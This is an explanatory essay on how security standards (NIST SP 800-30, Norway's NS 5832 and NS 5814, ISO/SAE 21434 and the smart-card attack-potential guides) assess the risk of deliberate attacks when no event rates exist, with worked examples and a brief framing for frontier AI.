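# Assessing security risk without event rates: methods from security standards and their use for frontier AI

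## What risk means, and why security often lacks event rates

Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would cause, in order to decide which precautions are worth taking. Engineers and insurers often estimate the probability of a failure from how often it has happened before. Security assessors deal with intentional harm, and they often have few past events to count. Companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) have the same problem when they assess whether a new model could help someone make a weapon or break into a power grid.

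Standards bodies and government agencies that lack event rates have scored something else, such as the attacker's skill, the weakness of the defence, the effort an attack needs or the damage it would do. We call such a quantity a substitute because it stands in for the probability of a harmful event. We start with a risk that needs no substitute, to show what a substitute has to replace.

### A risk with a base rate

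Suppose a water company runs 200 pumps of the same model, and its maintenance log for the past five years shows 20 breakdowns. That is 20 failures in 1,000 pump-years, or 0.02 per pump per year. This figure is a base rate: how often an event of a given kind has occurred, per unit of time or exposure, in a comparable population. If each breakdown costs €50,000, the expected loss for one pump is

$$0.02 \text{ per year} \times €50{,}000 = €1{,}000 \text{ per year.}$$

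TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* notes that engineers often define risk as this product. It is measured in money per year, which makes it easy to act on. A seal that halves the failure rate saves €500 per pump per year, so the company should fit it if it costs €300 a year but not if it costs €700. The company can also find out if its estimate of the failure rate is wrong. Its 200 pumps should produce about four breakdowns next year, and fifteen would be a strong sign that the rate has changed.

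The product does throw information away. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of losing €1 billion also comes to €1,000 a year, and few people would regard that as the same risk as a pump with a worn seal. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to "probability times consequence" on this ground. They proposed instead that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and its damage $x_i$, and the risk is the whole set:

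$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N.$$

Sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up their probabilities, starting with the worst, gives a curve that shows the probability of suffering at least a given amount of damage. Expected loss reduces this curve to a single number, the mean of the distribution it describes.

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American analysis of nuclear accidents, objected that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding an "other" category and estimating its probability as they would for any other category, starting from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. Garrick later still identified incompleteness as the main criticism of quantitative risk analysis. It is probably a bigger problem in security, because an intelligent opponent has good reason to look for scenarios the defender left off the list.

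### Frequency and degree of belief

The $p_i$ in those triplets can be a frequency or a probability, and much of the confusion about security risk comes from treating the two as the same. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, like the pump company's 0.02. A probability, as Kaplan and Garrick use the term, is a number that expresses how confident someone is, given what they know.

"On the Quantitative Definition of Risk" uses a lottery basket to connect probability, meaning a degree of confidence, with frequency. Suppose the basket holds well-mixed coupons numbered 1 to 1,000, and you are about to draw one. "Probability 0.632" means the confidence you have that its number will be 632 or lower. You can then use the same number to express that much confidence about a horse race, or about a reactor accident that will happen once or never. On this view, a shortage of data is no reason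 to avoid probabilities, because their purpose is to handle a lack of data.

An analyst can also combine the two ideas. If she does not know how often a new pump will fail, she can assign probabilities to the possible failure rates and revise them by Bayes' theorem (the rule for updating a probability on new evidence) as the pumps run. Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at identical probabilities. That may be right in principle, but it helps less in security than in engineering, because the evidence is often secret and two assessors seldom have the same evidence. Aven (2010) makes the dependence on evidence explicit by including the assessor's background knowledge, with its assumptions, in the description of a risk.

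Security standards mostly use the word "likelihood", which covers estimates of how probable an event is, whether they come from frequencies or from judgement.

### Why the record runs short

*Risk Management & Governance Knowledge Area* (Burnap, 2021) cites the risk researcher Ortwin Renn's distinction between routine risks, such as car accidents, which have statistics, and uncertain risks, which are unpredictable. Deliberate attacks tend to be uncertain risks, for four reasons.

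Serious attacks are rare, so their rates are hard to estimate. If one event occurs in ten years, the usual 95% interval for a constant rate runs from once in 400 years to more than once every two years. Engineers get around this by pooling data from similar equipment. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, an analyst supplements a turbine's short history with that of similar turbines at similar plants. Pooling works less well for embassies or banks, which are much less alike than turbines because attackers choose between them.

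Many attacks also go unrecorded. Victims may keep quiet, and some never learn they were attacked. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (NIST Special Publication 800-30, Revision 1, 2012) describes adversaries with high intent as very concerned to avoid detection while they prepare future attacks. Vandals who deface a website don't have this concern, so a log of known incidents will tend to over-represent less serious attackers.

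Unlike mechanical faults, attackers adapt to defenses. NIST calls this threat shifting, and the guide distinguishes four forms: attackers can wait, pick a less protected target, put more resources into the attempt or change their method. Each form makes past attack counts unreliable for predicting future ones. If attacks stop after a company hardens its network, the count doesn't show whether the attackers have given up, moved to a supplier or gone quiet for a few months of reconnaissance.

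Some systems, such as frontier AI, are too new to have a history of events. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that most AI risk standards were written for narrow systems, and that the technology has changed too fast for a stable scientific consensus to form. A model can be out of date before anyone has collected a useful record of its misuse, and its successor will have different abilities.

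### How little an empty record proves

People often take a clean record as reassurance: ten years and no attack, so the risk must be small. A short calculation shows how small. Assume that attacks arrive independently at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per year, which is the Poisson model. The chance of seeing none in $T$ years is then $e^{-\lambda T}$. To find the highest rate that ten empty years leave standing at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5% and solve:

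$$e^{-10\lambda} = 0.05, \qquad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{10} \approx 0.3 \text{ per year.}$$

A site that is attacked about every three years on average has about a one in twenty chance of going a decade without an attack. At that rate, the chance of at least one attack in the coming year is about 26%. To lower the bound to one attack in a thousand years, the assessor would need about 3,000 attack-free years, or ten attack-free years at each of 300 comparable sites.

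Bayes' theorem does not solve the problem of having no recorded events. An assessor who starts by treating all rates as equally plausible ends up 95% sure that the true rate is below 0.3, the same figure as before. An assessor who had good reason to expect attacks will be less reassured.

Both routes also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they assume that the log is complete and that the attack rate is constant. If defenders notice only one attack in ten, the same decade without a recorded attack is consistent with up to about three attacks a year. Threat shifting undermines the second assumption. If the rate can vary, the ten years of records limit only the average rate over that period, and not the rate next year, when attackers may have a new tool or motive.

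### Three official definitions

None of this would matter much if "risk" did not require a likelihood, and the main standards differ on how far it does.

ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general guidelines on managing risk, defines risk most loosely, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". As Ziosi and colleagues point out, this includes opportunities as well as harms, so a product that might sell twice as well as forecast carries risk in this sense. The definition doesn't mention probability, but according to the notes on the same wording in ISO's 2009 vocabulary, reproduced in InterPARES Trust's *ISO 73, 2009*, people often express risk as a combination of consequences and likelihood. The current edition of ISO 31000 dates from 2018. ISO is revising it, and its *Risk management* project page lists a ballot on a committee draft opening on 7 January 2026.

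ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for people who draft safety standards, defines risk much more narrowly. Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, gives the wording of the guide's 1999 edition, the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". This definition covers only harm and requires a probability, so an assessor who cannot supply one has, strictly, not assessed the risk. Ziosi and colleagues, who describe the 2014 edition in similar terms, prefer it for frontier AI because it is about protecting people.

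NIST sits between the two. Its guide treats risk as a measure of how far a potential event threatens an entity, "typically" a function of the adverse impact and the likelihood of occurrence. Likelihood stays in, then, but the guide has its own way of arriving at one. (A Norwegian security standard goes further and drops likelihood from the definition altogether.)

### How NIST scores the likelihood of an attack

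For accidents, equipment failures and natural disasters, NIST tells assessors to estimate likelihood from historical evidence and other empirical data. For attacks, assessors typically judge three characteristics of the adversary, each on a five-step scale from very low to very high.

The capability scale runs from an adversary with very limited resources and expertise to a well-resourced group that can sustain many coordinated attacks at once. Intent ranges from defacing or disrupting a system to destroying an organisation's core mission. Targeting ranges from an adversary who may have no particular victim in mind to one who uses reconnaissance and persistently pursues specific people, suppliers or information.

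The assessor uses these to judge how likely the adversary is to start the attack. The guide sets out one scale for this judgement and a different one for accidents.

| Label | Score (0–100, or 0–10) | Attack | Error, accident or act of nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 96–100, or 10 | Almost certain | Almost certain, or more than 100 times a year |
| High | 80–95, or 8 | Highly likely | Highly likely, or 10 to 100 times a year |
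| Moderate | 21–79, or 5 | Somewhat likely | Somewhat likely, or 1 to 10 times a year |
| Low | 5–20, or 2 | Unlikely | Unlikely, or less than once a year but more than once in 10 years |
| Very low | 0–4, or 0 | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely, or less than once in 10 years |

The accident column has yearly rates and the attack column has only adjectives. (Even with rates, ten clean years could not separate "low" from "very low", since the bound of 0.3 a year falls inside "low".)

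The assessor next judges how likely the attack is to cause harm once it has started, based on the adversary's capability and the severity of the vulnerability (the weakness the attack would use). A lookup table combines this judgement with the likelihood that the attack starts. For example, an attack that is unlikely to start but almost certain to do harm if it does has a "moderate" overall likelihood. A second lookup table, called a risk matrix, combines this overall likelihood with the level of impact to give a level of risk.

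NIST explains in a footnote that the result is a "likelihood score", which assessors assign from the available evidence, experience and expert judgement. An 8 therefore does not mean an 80% chance, or that an event is four times as likely as one scored 2. The guide also lets assessors choose how to combine capability, intent and targeting, and the choice can change the rating. For example, if an adversary scores 8 for capability, 5 for intent and 2 for targeting, the average is 5, which is "moderate". An assessor who reasons that an attack needs all three might instead use the lowest score, 2, which is "low".

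The score is also not a degree of belief in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, because nothing ties "highly likely" to a number of coupons in a basket. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, makes the same distinction between analyses that compute probabilities and assessments that end in adjectives such as "small". The pump company cannot use an adjective to calculate whether a €300 precaution is worth buying.

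The NIST guide does list historical records of successful and unsuccessful attacks among its inputs, and it allows for estimated frequencies where an attack is almost certain. It also states that risk assessments are often not precise measurements. Where no usable rate exists, a documented judgement about a named kind of adversary is better than an invented rate, and it may be enough for deciding which systems to protect first.

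How far a score like this can be relied on has to be judged separately for each method, but the same three questions apply whether the method rates a smart card or an AI model. The first is what the score measures in place of an event rate. NIST's score records assessors' opinions of an attacker, which are quite different from the chance of an attack. The second is whether anyone has checked the score against outcomes, as the water company can check its 0.02 against next year's breakdowns. The third is what the score leaves out.

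## A Norwegian security standard that leaves out likelihood

Unlike NIST, Norway's standards body took likelihood out of its definition of security risk, in a series of standards published between 2012 and 2014.

In 2010, three Norwegian security and police authorities issued a joint guide on terrorism that treated total risk as the outcome of three variables: value, vulnerability and threat. A working group then built a series of standards on this idea. NS 5830 (2012) covers terminology, NS 5831 (2014) the management of security risk, and NS 5832 (2014) its analysis. Busmundrud, Maal and colleagues (2015) at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) recount this history in *Tilnærminger til risikovurderinger for tilsiktede uønskede handlinger* ("Approaches to risk assessment for intentional unwanted acts").

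The series defines security risk as the relationship between the threat to an asset and the asset's vulnerability to that threat. Norwegians call this the three-factor model, with the value of the asset as the third factor. The working group left likelihood out on purpose. (The phrase "relationship between" can also mean a ratio in Norwegian. Busmundrud and colleagues point out that dividing threat by vulnerability would make a badly protected building less risky than a well protected one, and they suggest other wording.)

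Norway already had a general standard for risk assessment, NS 5814 (2008), which defined risk as the combination of the likelihood and the consequence of an unwanted event. Norwegian normally uses one word, *sannsynlighet*, for both "probability" and "likelihood", and NS 5814 allowed assessors to express it in words or as a number. They could therefore follow the standard without statistics on past attacks.

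### One building under NS 5832

This example uses an invented government agency with 400 staff in a city-centre office. Its server room holds a register of people who live at secret addresses because someone has threatened them. The ratings below are also invented, but the steps follow the order outlined in *On How to Describe Security Risk?* (Sheikhi, 2015), a master's thesis on the standard. Standard Norge's *NS 5835:2024* (2024), a later standard for construction projects that relies on NS 5832, explains the purpose of most of the steps.

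The agency starts by defining what it needs from the assessment and bringing together people who know the building, the computer systems and the work. This group lists the agency's assets and ranks them by the consequences of losing them. Staff lives come first and the register second. The group then sets security targets, which state how much loss the agency can accept. It can accept a broken window or a day's closure, but not a death or a leaked address.

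In the threat assessment, the group then asks who might attack these assets and how. It identifies an extremist organisation that has the means and the wish to bomb the state, and a criminal gang hunting for a witness. It develops two scenarios, one in which the extremists park a van bomb outside the building and one in which the gang bribes a technician to copy the register. Someone suggests a missile strike by a foreign state, but the group leaves it out as far-fetched.

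For each scenario, the group then looks for weaknesses in the existing protection. It finds that a van can park four metres from the front wall and that technicians can search the register without leaving a trace in the system. It rates the vulnerability as high in both cases.

The group judges each risk by weighing the three factors together, rather than multiplying them as American homeland security agencies have done. Both scenarios involve a very valuable asset, a capable and hostile attacker, and an obvious weakness, so the group rates both risks as high. It presents its assessment to the agency's managers, chooses a strategy, and recommends bollards to counter the van and a log of every search to counter the bribed technician. The possible strategies include preventing the risk, spreading it, transferring it to someone else, removing the asset and accepting the risk. Sheikhi objects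 that transferring a risk can have wide effects on society. For example, if the bollards only divert the van to the hospital next door, they protect the agency without making the city safer.

The group never had to record how likely the extremists were to pick this agency out of hundreds of public buildings.

### The same building under NS 5814

The Norwegian Defence Estates Agency, which has carried out security assessments since 2002, uses both standards. Most of the work above would carry over to its version of NS 5814. A group of three to six people maps the building and its assets, and chooses scenarios that represent what could happen, though not necessarily the most probable ones. The group then judges how far each attacker could get before anyone stopped them. It assesses the consequences as if the protective measures were missing or had failed.

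The group also judges how likely it is that someone attempts the attack and succeeds, and combines this with the consequences in a risk matrix. Suppose the police have told our agency that gangs bribed staff at two similar offices in the past three years, and nobody has seen any sign of extremists taking an interest in the building. The results might look like this:

| | Van bomb | Bribed technician |
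|---|---|---|
| Value of the asset | Very high | High |
| Threat | High | High |
| Vulnerability | High | High |
| **Risk under NS 5832** | **High** | **High** |
| Likelihood of a successful attack | Low | High |
| Consequence | Very high | High |
| **Risk under NS 5814** | **Moderate** | **High** |

If the agency can afford only one measure this year, it would choose the search log based on the NS 5814 result. Under NS 5832 both risks are high, so the managers have to choose between them. However, the NS 5814 ranking depends on the van bomb's likelihood being rated "low" because nobody has noticed any preparations, which is weak evidence if the attacker hides them.

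### What the 2015 comparison found

The Defence Estates Agency commissioned FFI to compare the two methods. Busmundrud and colleagues analysed standards, official guides and research literature. They also held telephone interviews of 40 to 90 minutes with nine people from different sides of the debate between November 2014 and January 2015. The report summarises each interview under the respondent's name.

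The study is good evidence about the two procedures and what experts thought of them, but much weaker evidence about how well the procedures work. Only one respondent came from the Defence Estates Agency and commented on the agency's use of the standards. Real assessments contain sensitive and often classified information, so the researchers saw only a few. They did not compare ratings with later attacks, which would hardly have been possible.

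The researchers found the two methods very similar. They differed in whether assessors judged separately if an attack would happen and succeed, and in how assessors presented the results. Neither method communicated uncertainty. A risk matrix is easy to understand but can suggest more certainty than the assessors have. The usual pictures of the three-factor model, a triangle or three linked circles, show only which factors the assessors used. The Defence Estates Agency had its own one-dimensional scale for three-factor results, which the researchers considered adequate for showing the level of risk, but it didn't show uncertainty either. In our example, the managers can't tell from "high" whether the group based its rating on two police warnings or a hunch. A later study in FFI's archive explains that this is hard to fix for terrorism because an assessor would ideally have to communicate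 what she doesn't know.

Busmundrud and colleagues concluded that a security assessment cannot avoid a knowledge-based judgement of likelihood, even if the assessor follows NS 5832. By "knowledge-based" they mean a degree of belief rather than a frequency. Their main argument is that choosing scenarios already involves such a judgement, because no group can assess every imaginable attack. When our group dropped the missile strike and kept the van bomb and the bribe, it in effect gave the missile strike a probability of zero and the other two the same full weight. The researchers call this an indirect, binary use of probability. They are also tempted to speak of "unconscious probability", since a group may leave out some scenarios because nobody thought of them.

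A spending decision can imply a likelihood as well. Suppose the bollards cost 10 million kroner, last 20 years and would certainly stop a bomb that would otherwise cause 2 billion kroner of harm. They cost 500,000 kroner a year, so they pay for themselves if the yearly probability of the bomb is above

$$\frac{500{,}000}{2{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{4{,}000}.$$

A manager who wants value for money has to judge whether the true likelihood is above or below one in 4,000, even if nobody writes that judgement down. The judgement is unnecessary if the manager believes, as many in security do, that the state owes its staff protection at almost any price.

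### Why frequencies don't settle it

FFI's researchers did not think that better statistics would solve the problem. They illustrated this with Norwegian bank robberies, which are deliberate acts but far more common than terrorism. There were 154 robberies between 1999 and 2012. The yearly rate fell from 2.2% of branches in 1999 to 0.1% in 2006, then rose to about 0.9% in 2010 and 2011.

From these figures the researchers calculated a 90% interval of 0.15% to 2.4% for a given branch's chance of being robbed in a year, or one robbery every 42 to 667 years. For a bank with 140 branches, the chance of at least one robbery in the coming year is then between 20% and 97%. They say an informed guess of once in 100 to 1,000 years would have been about as useful.

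Part of that width comes from treating the changes over the period as random scatter. A bank manager in 2012 would have been right to give recent years more weight, which would have narrowed the range. But this supports the researchers' broader point, because deciding which years are still relevant requires knowing why the rate changed, and that information isn't in the table of robberies.

### The case for leaving likelihood out

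Supporters of NS 5832 can use the same bank figures. They can argue that if 154 recorded robberies leave a sixteen-fold range, nobody can say much about the likelihood of a van bomb at one particular agency. In interviews, Norwegian security professionals who defended the standard argued that the probability of a deliberate attack is often difficult or impossible to estimate. The attacker plans, adapts to the defences and hides his intentions. On this view, the "low" in our matrix is a guess presented as a finding.

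The guess also lowered the van bomb from a high risk to a moderate one, and a moderate risk is easy to leave for next year's budget. Likelihood can become an excuse for doing nothing about attacks that would be catastrophic. A low likelihood rating is also a poor defence after an attack. People who had expected the agency to analyse its risks and spend its money sensibly then ask why it failed to protect its staff.

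Defenders have supported this argument with a case in which physical security measures that should have been in place were missing. The case is a weak example because a low probability estimate didn't stop the government from deciding on the measures. It had decided on them years earlier but failed to carry them out.

They also have a reasonable reply to the point about hidden probabilities. Deciding that a scenario is credible enough to examine is much easier than ranking it. Our group can confidently rule out a missile strike without knowing whether the yearly chance of a van bomb is one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. Leaving likelihood out of the result at least keeps the group from claiming knowledge it doesn't have.

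The three-factor model fits best where an organisation will not tolerate any loss. The agency's target is that no address leaks from the register, so it needs to know whether the existing protection would stop the gang. Estimating how often gangs try adds little.

### The objection from priorities

Most organisations, however, have more than one asset of this kind, and all have limited budgets. Critics of NS 5832 argue that without likelihood, a remote scenario ranks alongside a probable one, so organisations will spend too much on remote scenarios. Our agency's managers, for example, received identical ratings for two attacks that they could have told apart using the agency's own evidence.

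The group would have been judging likelihood under another name if it had rated the threat from the extremists as "low" because they had shown no interest in this building. A supporter might say that it should have done so, since NS 5832 would then separate the two scenarios and rank them in the same order as NS 5814. But NS 5832 separates them only if threat ratings include the chance that an attacker picks this target, and assessors then need a definition of that chance and a way to explain their judgement.

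The argument over leaving out probability has been hard to settle partly because assessors use it for two things. They use it to forecast whether an attack will happen, and to give less weight to events that are unlikely. People who want to leave it out mostly object that nobody can make the forecast, while their critics mostly worry that without the weighting, everything terrible would look equally urgent. Both can be right, because assessors may need the weighting even if nobody can make the forecast.

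Some practitioners have tried to compromise by estimating probability during the assessment but leaving it out of the final risk rating. This lets the assessors use what they know about the gang and the extremists. It does little to help the managers who have to divide the money, because they would still see two high risks.

### Fitting the three factors into a general definition

A different response is to show that the two definitions are similar. Busmundrud and colleagues quote the risk researchers Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn, who define risk as uncertainty about, and severity of, the consequences of an activity for something that people value. This definition has no separate term for probability, and it covers accidents such as a burst pipe as well as attacks such as a bombing.

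The three factors fit into it as follows. Let $A$ be the attack, $C$ its consequences and $U$ the uncertainty about both, so that risk is described by $(A, C, U)$:

- The threat is the attack together with the uncertainty about whether it will occur, $(A, U)$.
- Vulnerability is the consequences and the uncertainty about them, given that the attack occurs, $(C, U \mid A)$.
- Value needs no term of its own, because consequences only count if they affect something people value.

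*On the Application of the Safety-II Concept in a Security Context* (2019) proposes a similar approach. It combines the threat to something of value with vulnerability, taking into account how well the organisation can cope. It also makes explicit the uncertainty about whether the threat scenario will occur and how vulnerable the organisation is.

For the van bomb, our group would report that it is very uncertain whether the extremists will try, but fairly sure that nothing would stop them if they did. That is more informative than either "high" or "moderate". Probability is then one way to express the uncertainty, and the group can add how well supported each judgement is. So safety engineers and security staff can use the same definition of risk. To choose between the bollards and the search log, however, the agency still needs to express the uncertainty in a form that allows comparison.

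### The editions now in force

The general standard, NS 5814, has since moved in this direction. Standard Norge's catalogue entry for *NS 5814:2008* (2008) lists that edition as withdrawn and replaced by NS 5814:2021, with a correction from 2023. Standal, Holen and colleagues (2023) report in *An uncertain risk concept?* that the new edition defines risk as uncertainty about whether an unwanted event will happen and about its consequences. Assessors may still express risk through probabilities, but the people who wrote the standard emphasise that these are always subjective and do not estimate a true value.

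The Norwegian definition of security risk still leaves out likelihood. NS 5835, which Standard Norge issued in June 2024, repeats the 2014 definition, requires a qualitative analysis under NS 5832:2014, and refers readers to the 2012 and 2014 editions of the rest of the series. Because NS 5835 cites NS 5832 by year, a new edition of NS 5832 would not change what NS 5835 requires until NS 5835 was revised too. Teaching slides for the second edition of the Norwegian textbook *Risikoanalyse* also use the three-factor definition, in a chapter mostly about digital systems.

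So the two standards are now closer because NS 5814 no longer uses its probability-based definition. The effect on daily work may be small. Standal and colleagues interviewed twelve risk professionals at four Norwegian oil and gas companies about a similar change that the petroleum safety regulator made in 2015. Most said their methods had changed little, although several found it easier to discuss uncertainty with decision-makers without seeming vague. Oil companies deal mainly with accidents and already had well-developed calculations, so security teams might respond differently.

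NS 5835 also shows that likelihood is hard to leave out in practice. Under its guidance on threats, assessors should prioritise the possible attackers and the actions they might take. The agency in our example could rank the gang above the extremists because of the two police warnings, but that would be a judgement of likelihood, and the assessment has no place to record one.

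## Scoring the effort an attack needs, for smart cards and cars

The Norwegian agency rated its attackers in words such as "high". Laboratories that test the chips in bank cards use a finer scale to score the effort an attack would take, which they call attack potential. The term comes from the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. The scheme's evaluation method is ISO/IEC 18045, now in its fourth edition (ISO/IEC, 2026). Car makers use an adapted version of attack potential from ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles.

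Effort is easier to check than an attacker's intentions, because a laboratory can try the attack. Under the evaluation manual from Common Criteria (2022), evaluators search published research and the developer's own documents for possible weaknesses, then try to exploit them. At the second-highest level of testing, a product fails if an attacker with less than "high" attack potential could break it. Evaluators report any harder attack they find as a residual vulnerability, and they describe their tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. A pass means that the product withstood attackers of a given strength, but it can't be used to predict how often anyone will attack.

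### Five factors and four bands

Assessors add up points for five factors. Elapsed time covers finding a weakness, developing an attack and carrying it out. Expertise is the skill an attacker needs. Knowledge is the information about the product that she needs, from published manuals to closely guarded designs. Window of opportunity is about access, and a target that she can rarely get near scores more points. Equipment ranges from ordinary tools to custom-built machines. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, reproduce the example values in ISO/SAE 21434:

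| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

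A low total means an easy attack. Totals of 0 to 13 give high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

ISO/IEC 18045 names its bands after the attacker rather than the attack, so the labels run the other way: an attack that needs "high" attack potential has "low" feasibility. As *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) sets them out, the bands are basic (0–9), enhanced-basic (10–13), moderate (14–19), high (20–24) and beyond high (25 and above). The car standard merges the two easiest. (The same paper gives 10 points instead of 17 for up to six months under ISO/IEC 18045, so anyone comparing two scores should check which table the assessors used.)

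### An attack on a car's gateway

Suppose a manufacturer is assessing its gateway, the computer that passes messages between a car's internal networks. An attacker wants to load altered software onto it so that the car won't start until the owner pays a ransom. The gateway checks new software before accepting it. The assessors think an expert (6 points) could defeat this check within a month (4). She would need documents that the supplier shares only under a confidentiality agreement, which count as restricted knowledge (3). Access to a car is easy (1), but she would also need an oscilloscope and a device that disturbs the chip's power supply, which count as specialised equipment (4).

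$$4 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 4 = 18$$

The attack therefore has medium feasibility. The assessors then rate its impact on road users, from negligible to severe, in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. Here they rate it "major". The standard's example risk matrix assigns a risk value of 3 on a scale of 1 to 5 to an attack with medium feasibility and major impact, according to *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025). With high feasibility the value would have been 4, and with very low feasibility 1. The manufacturer then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk.

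A small change in one estimate can change the result substantially. If an assessor expects the attack to take five weeks instead of four, the score for elapsed time rises from 4 points to 17. The total rises to 31, feasibility falls from medium to very low, and the risk value falls from 3 to 1. This is the largest step in the table. Changing the attacker from expert to proficient would lower the original total by only three points and leave feasibility at medium.

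The choice of method matters as much. The points come from an annex of examples, which the standard does not require anyone to use. The annex also describes two other methods. One rates an attack only by whether the attacker works over a network, from nearby, locally or with physical access to the device. The other uses part of CVSS, a common scoring system for software vulnerabilities. Breier and Hou show that both rate every attack that requires physical access as very low, however weak the protection. Our attacker has to put her equipment on the gateway's circuit board, so either method would give the same attack a risk value of 1.

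The annexes also contain a formula for the last step, $R = 1 + I \cdot F$, where $I$ is impact and $F$ is feasibility. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (2026) uses it with an extra factor for how well an attack evades detection. Someone still has to choose numbers for "major" and "medium", so the formula is less exact than it looks next to the matrix.

### Who would want to do it

The risk matrix uses feasibility where NIST uses likelihood, and some users treat the two as the same. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) describes the matrix as combining impact with the "likelihood" of the attack path. Treating feasibility as likelihood is valid only if harder attacks are rarer. Other things being equal, they probably are, because fewer people can carry them out and an attacker with a choice will prefer an easier attack.

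But other things are rarely equal. Suppose 50,000 people could carry out a prank that sets off a car's horn, and each year one in a million of them tries, which makes 0.05 attempts a year. Suppose only 500 people could carry out the ransom attack, but it pays well enough that one in 50 tries each year, which makes ten attempts. The harder attack is then 200 times as common. The five factors cover part of what determines how many people could carry out an attack. They leave out motive, profit and how many people are looking for this kind of work.

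The definition of attack potential once referred to an adversary's "expertise, resources and motivation". *Model the System from Adversary Viewpoint* (2014) quotes this wording from the 2009 edition of ISO/IEC 15408, which contains the Common Criteria. None of the five factors scores motivation, but NIST's scale for intent does.

Leaving out the attacker's motive does little harm in a smart-card certificate, because a bank that buys the cards knows what its accounts hold and who has tried to rob them, and can account for motive itself. For cars, the omission has a different justification. Car makers can make an attack harder, but they can't do much about criminals' motives, which may change several times during the decade or more that a car stays on the road. A design that takes a lot of effort to attack will still take that effort when a new motive appears. This is a good reason to use attack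 potential to set design requirements, but it doesn't justify reading a risk value of 3 as a forecast.

### Finding an attack and repeating it

The expert in our example needed a month because she had to find a way past the software check. If she posts her method online, the next attacker doesn't need to find it again.

Smart-card evaluators separately score the two stages of an attack, which ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a rating guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, calls identification and exploitation. Identification covers creating the attack and showing that it works. The guide assumes that this stage produces a script, a set of step-by-step instructions. In exploitation, a different attacker follows the script on another card. The guide separates the stages because organisations that rely on certified cards need to know how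 much effort an attack takes once somebody has published the script.

The guide has its own point tables. It replaces window of opportunity with the number of sample cards an attacker needs, and adds a factor for special test samples. An invented attack that uses no such samples might score as follows:

| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a month, 3 | Under a day, 3 |
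| Expertise | Expert, 5 | Proficient, 2 |
| Knowledge | Restricted, 2 | Public, 0 |
| Access to cards | Fewer than 10, 0 | Fewer than 10, 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised, 3 | Specialised, 4 |
| **Total** | **13** | **9** |

The evaluators add the two totals. If the lowest total for any successful attack is 22 points, the card resists attackers of enhanced-basic potential, which covers 21 to 24 points here. A day's work adds three points in the second column but only one in the first, presumably because an attacker has to repeat the work in the second column for every card but makes the discovery only once.

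If the attack reveals a master key that all the cards share, the script will contain that key, so evaluators generally award no points for the second stage. The total drops to 13, which is too low for any rating. A manufacturer that gives each card its own key gets credit for it.

Adding the columns blurs the distinction again. An attack that took over a month (5), multiple experts (7), the most closely guarded design information (9), more than 100 cards (3) and multiple bespoke machines (7) would score 31 for identification alone. That is enough for the top band, even if the attack were then easy to repeat. The assumption about scripts has the opposite effect and understates the effort. ENISA describes full sharing between attackers as the worst case and notes that rival criminal groups may keep profitable methods to themselves.

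Ratings also have to change as attacks become familiar. When someone invents a new type of attack, the time spent developing it counts towards the score at first, even when evaluators apply the attack to other products. The certification body then sets a date, harmonised across the EU scheme, after which development time and expertise no longer earn points. Industry experts also revise the tables from time to time because computing power grows and tools become cheaper. Evaluators rate equipment mainly by purchase price. Anything up to €10,000 counts as standard and anything over €200,000 as bespoke, so a laser workstation can earn fewer points if its price falls. Expert help from an AI system could lower scores in a similar way. Developers can challenge a rating before certification, and if they and the laboratory can't agree, the certification body decides.

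### The Jeep attack of 2015

In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network while a journalist was driving it. They got in through the entertainment system, rewrote the software on one of its chips and used that chip to send commands to the rest of the car. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

ISO/SAE 21434 did not exist yet, but we can roughly apply its points. The work took months. Even if we assume less than half a year (17) and count the pair as multiple experts (8), the total is 25 before we add points for knowledge, access or equipment, so the feasibility is very low. Someone with a finished copy of their program would have needed perhaps a day (0), proficient skills (3), and no secret information, physical access or special equipment. That total of 3 is about the most feasible an attack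 can be. If the impact is severe, the risk value for the same car rises from 2 to 5.

Miller and Valasek left the chip-rewriting step out of what they published, so a copycat would have had to redo months of work. The effort needed to repeat an attack therefore depends partly on what its discoverers publish. Fiat Chrysler said it knew of no injuries caused by such an attack. But the company fixed the weakness before many people could try to exploit it, so the absence of known injuries doesn't show that nobody would have used an easy attack.

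The five factors also don't account for how many vehicles one discovery exposes. An attack that requires dismantling each car's gateway can score the same as one that can reach a million cars remotely.

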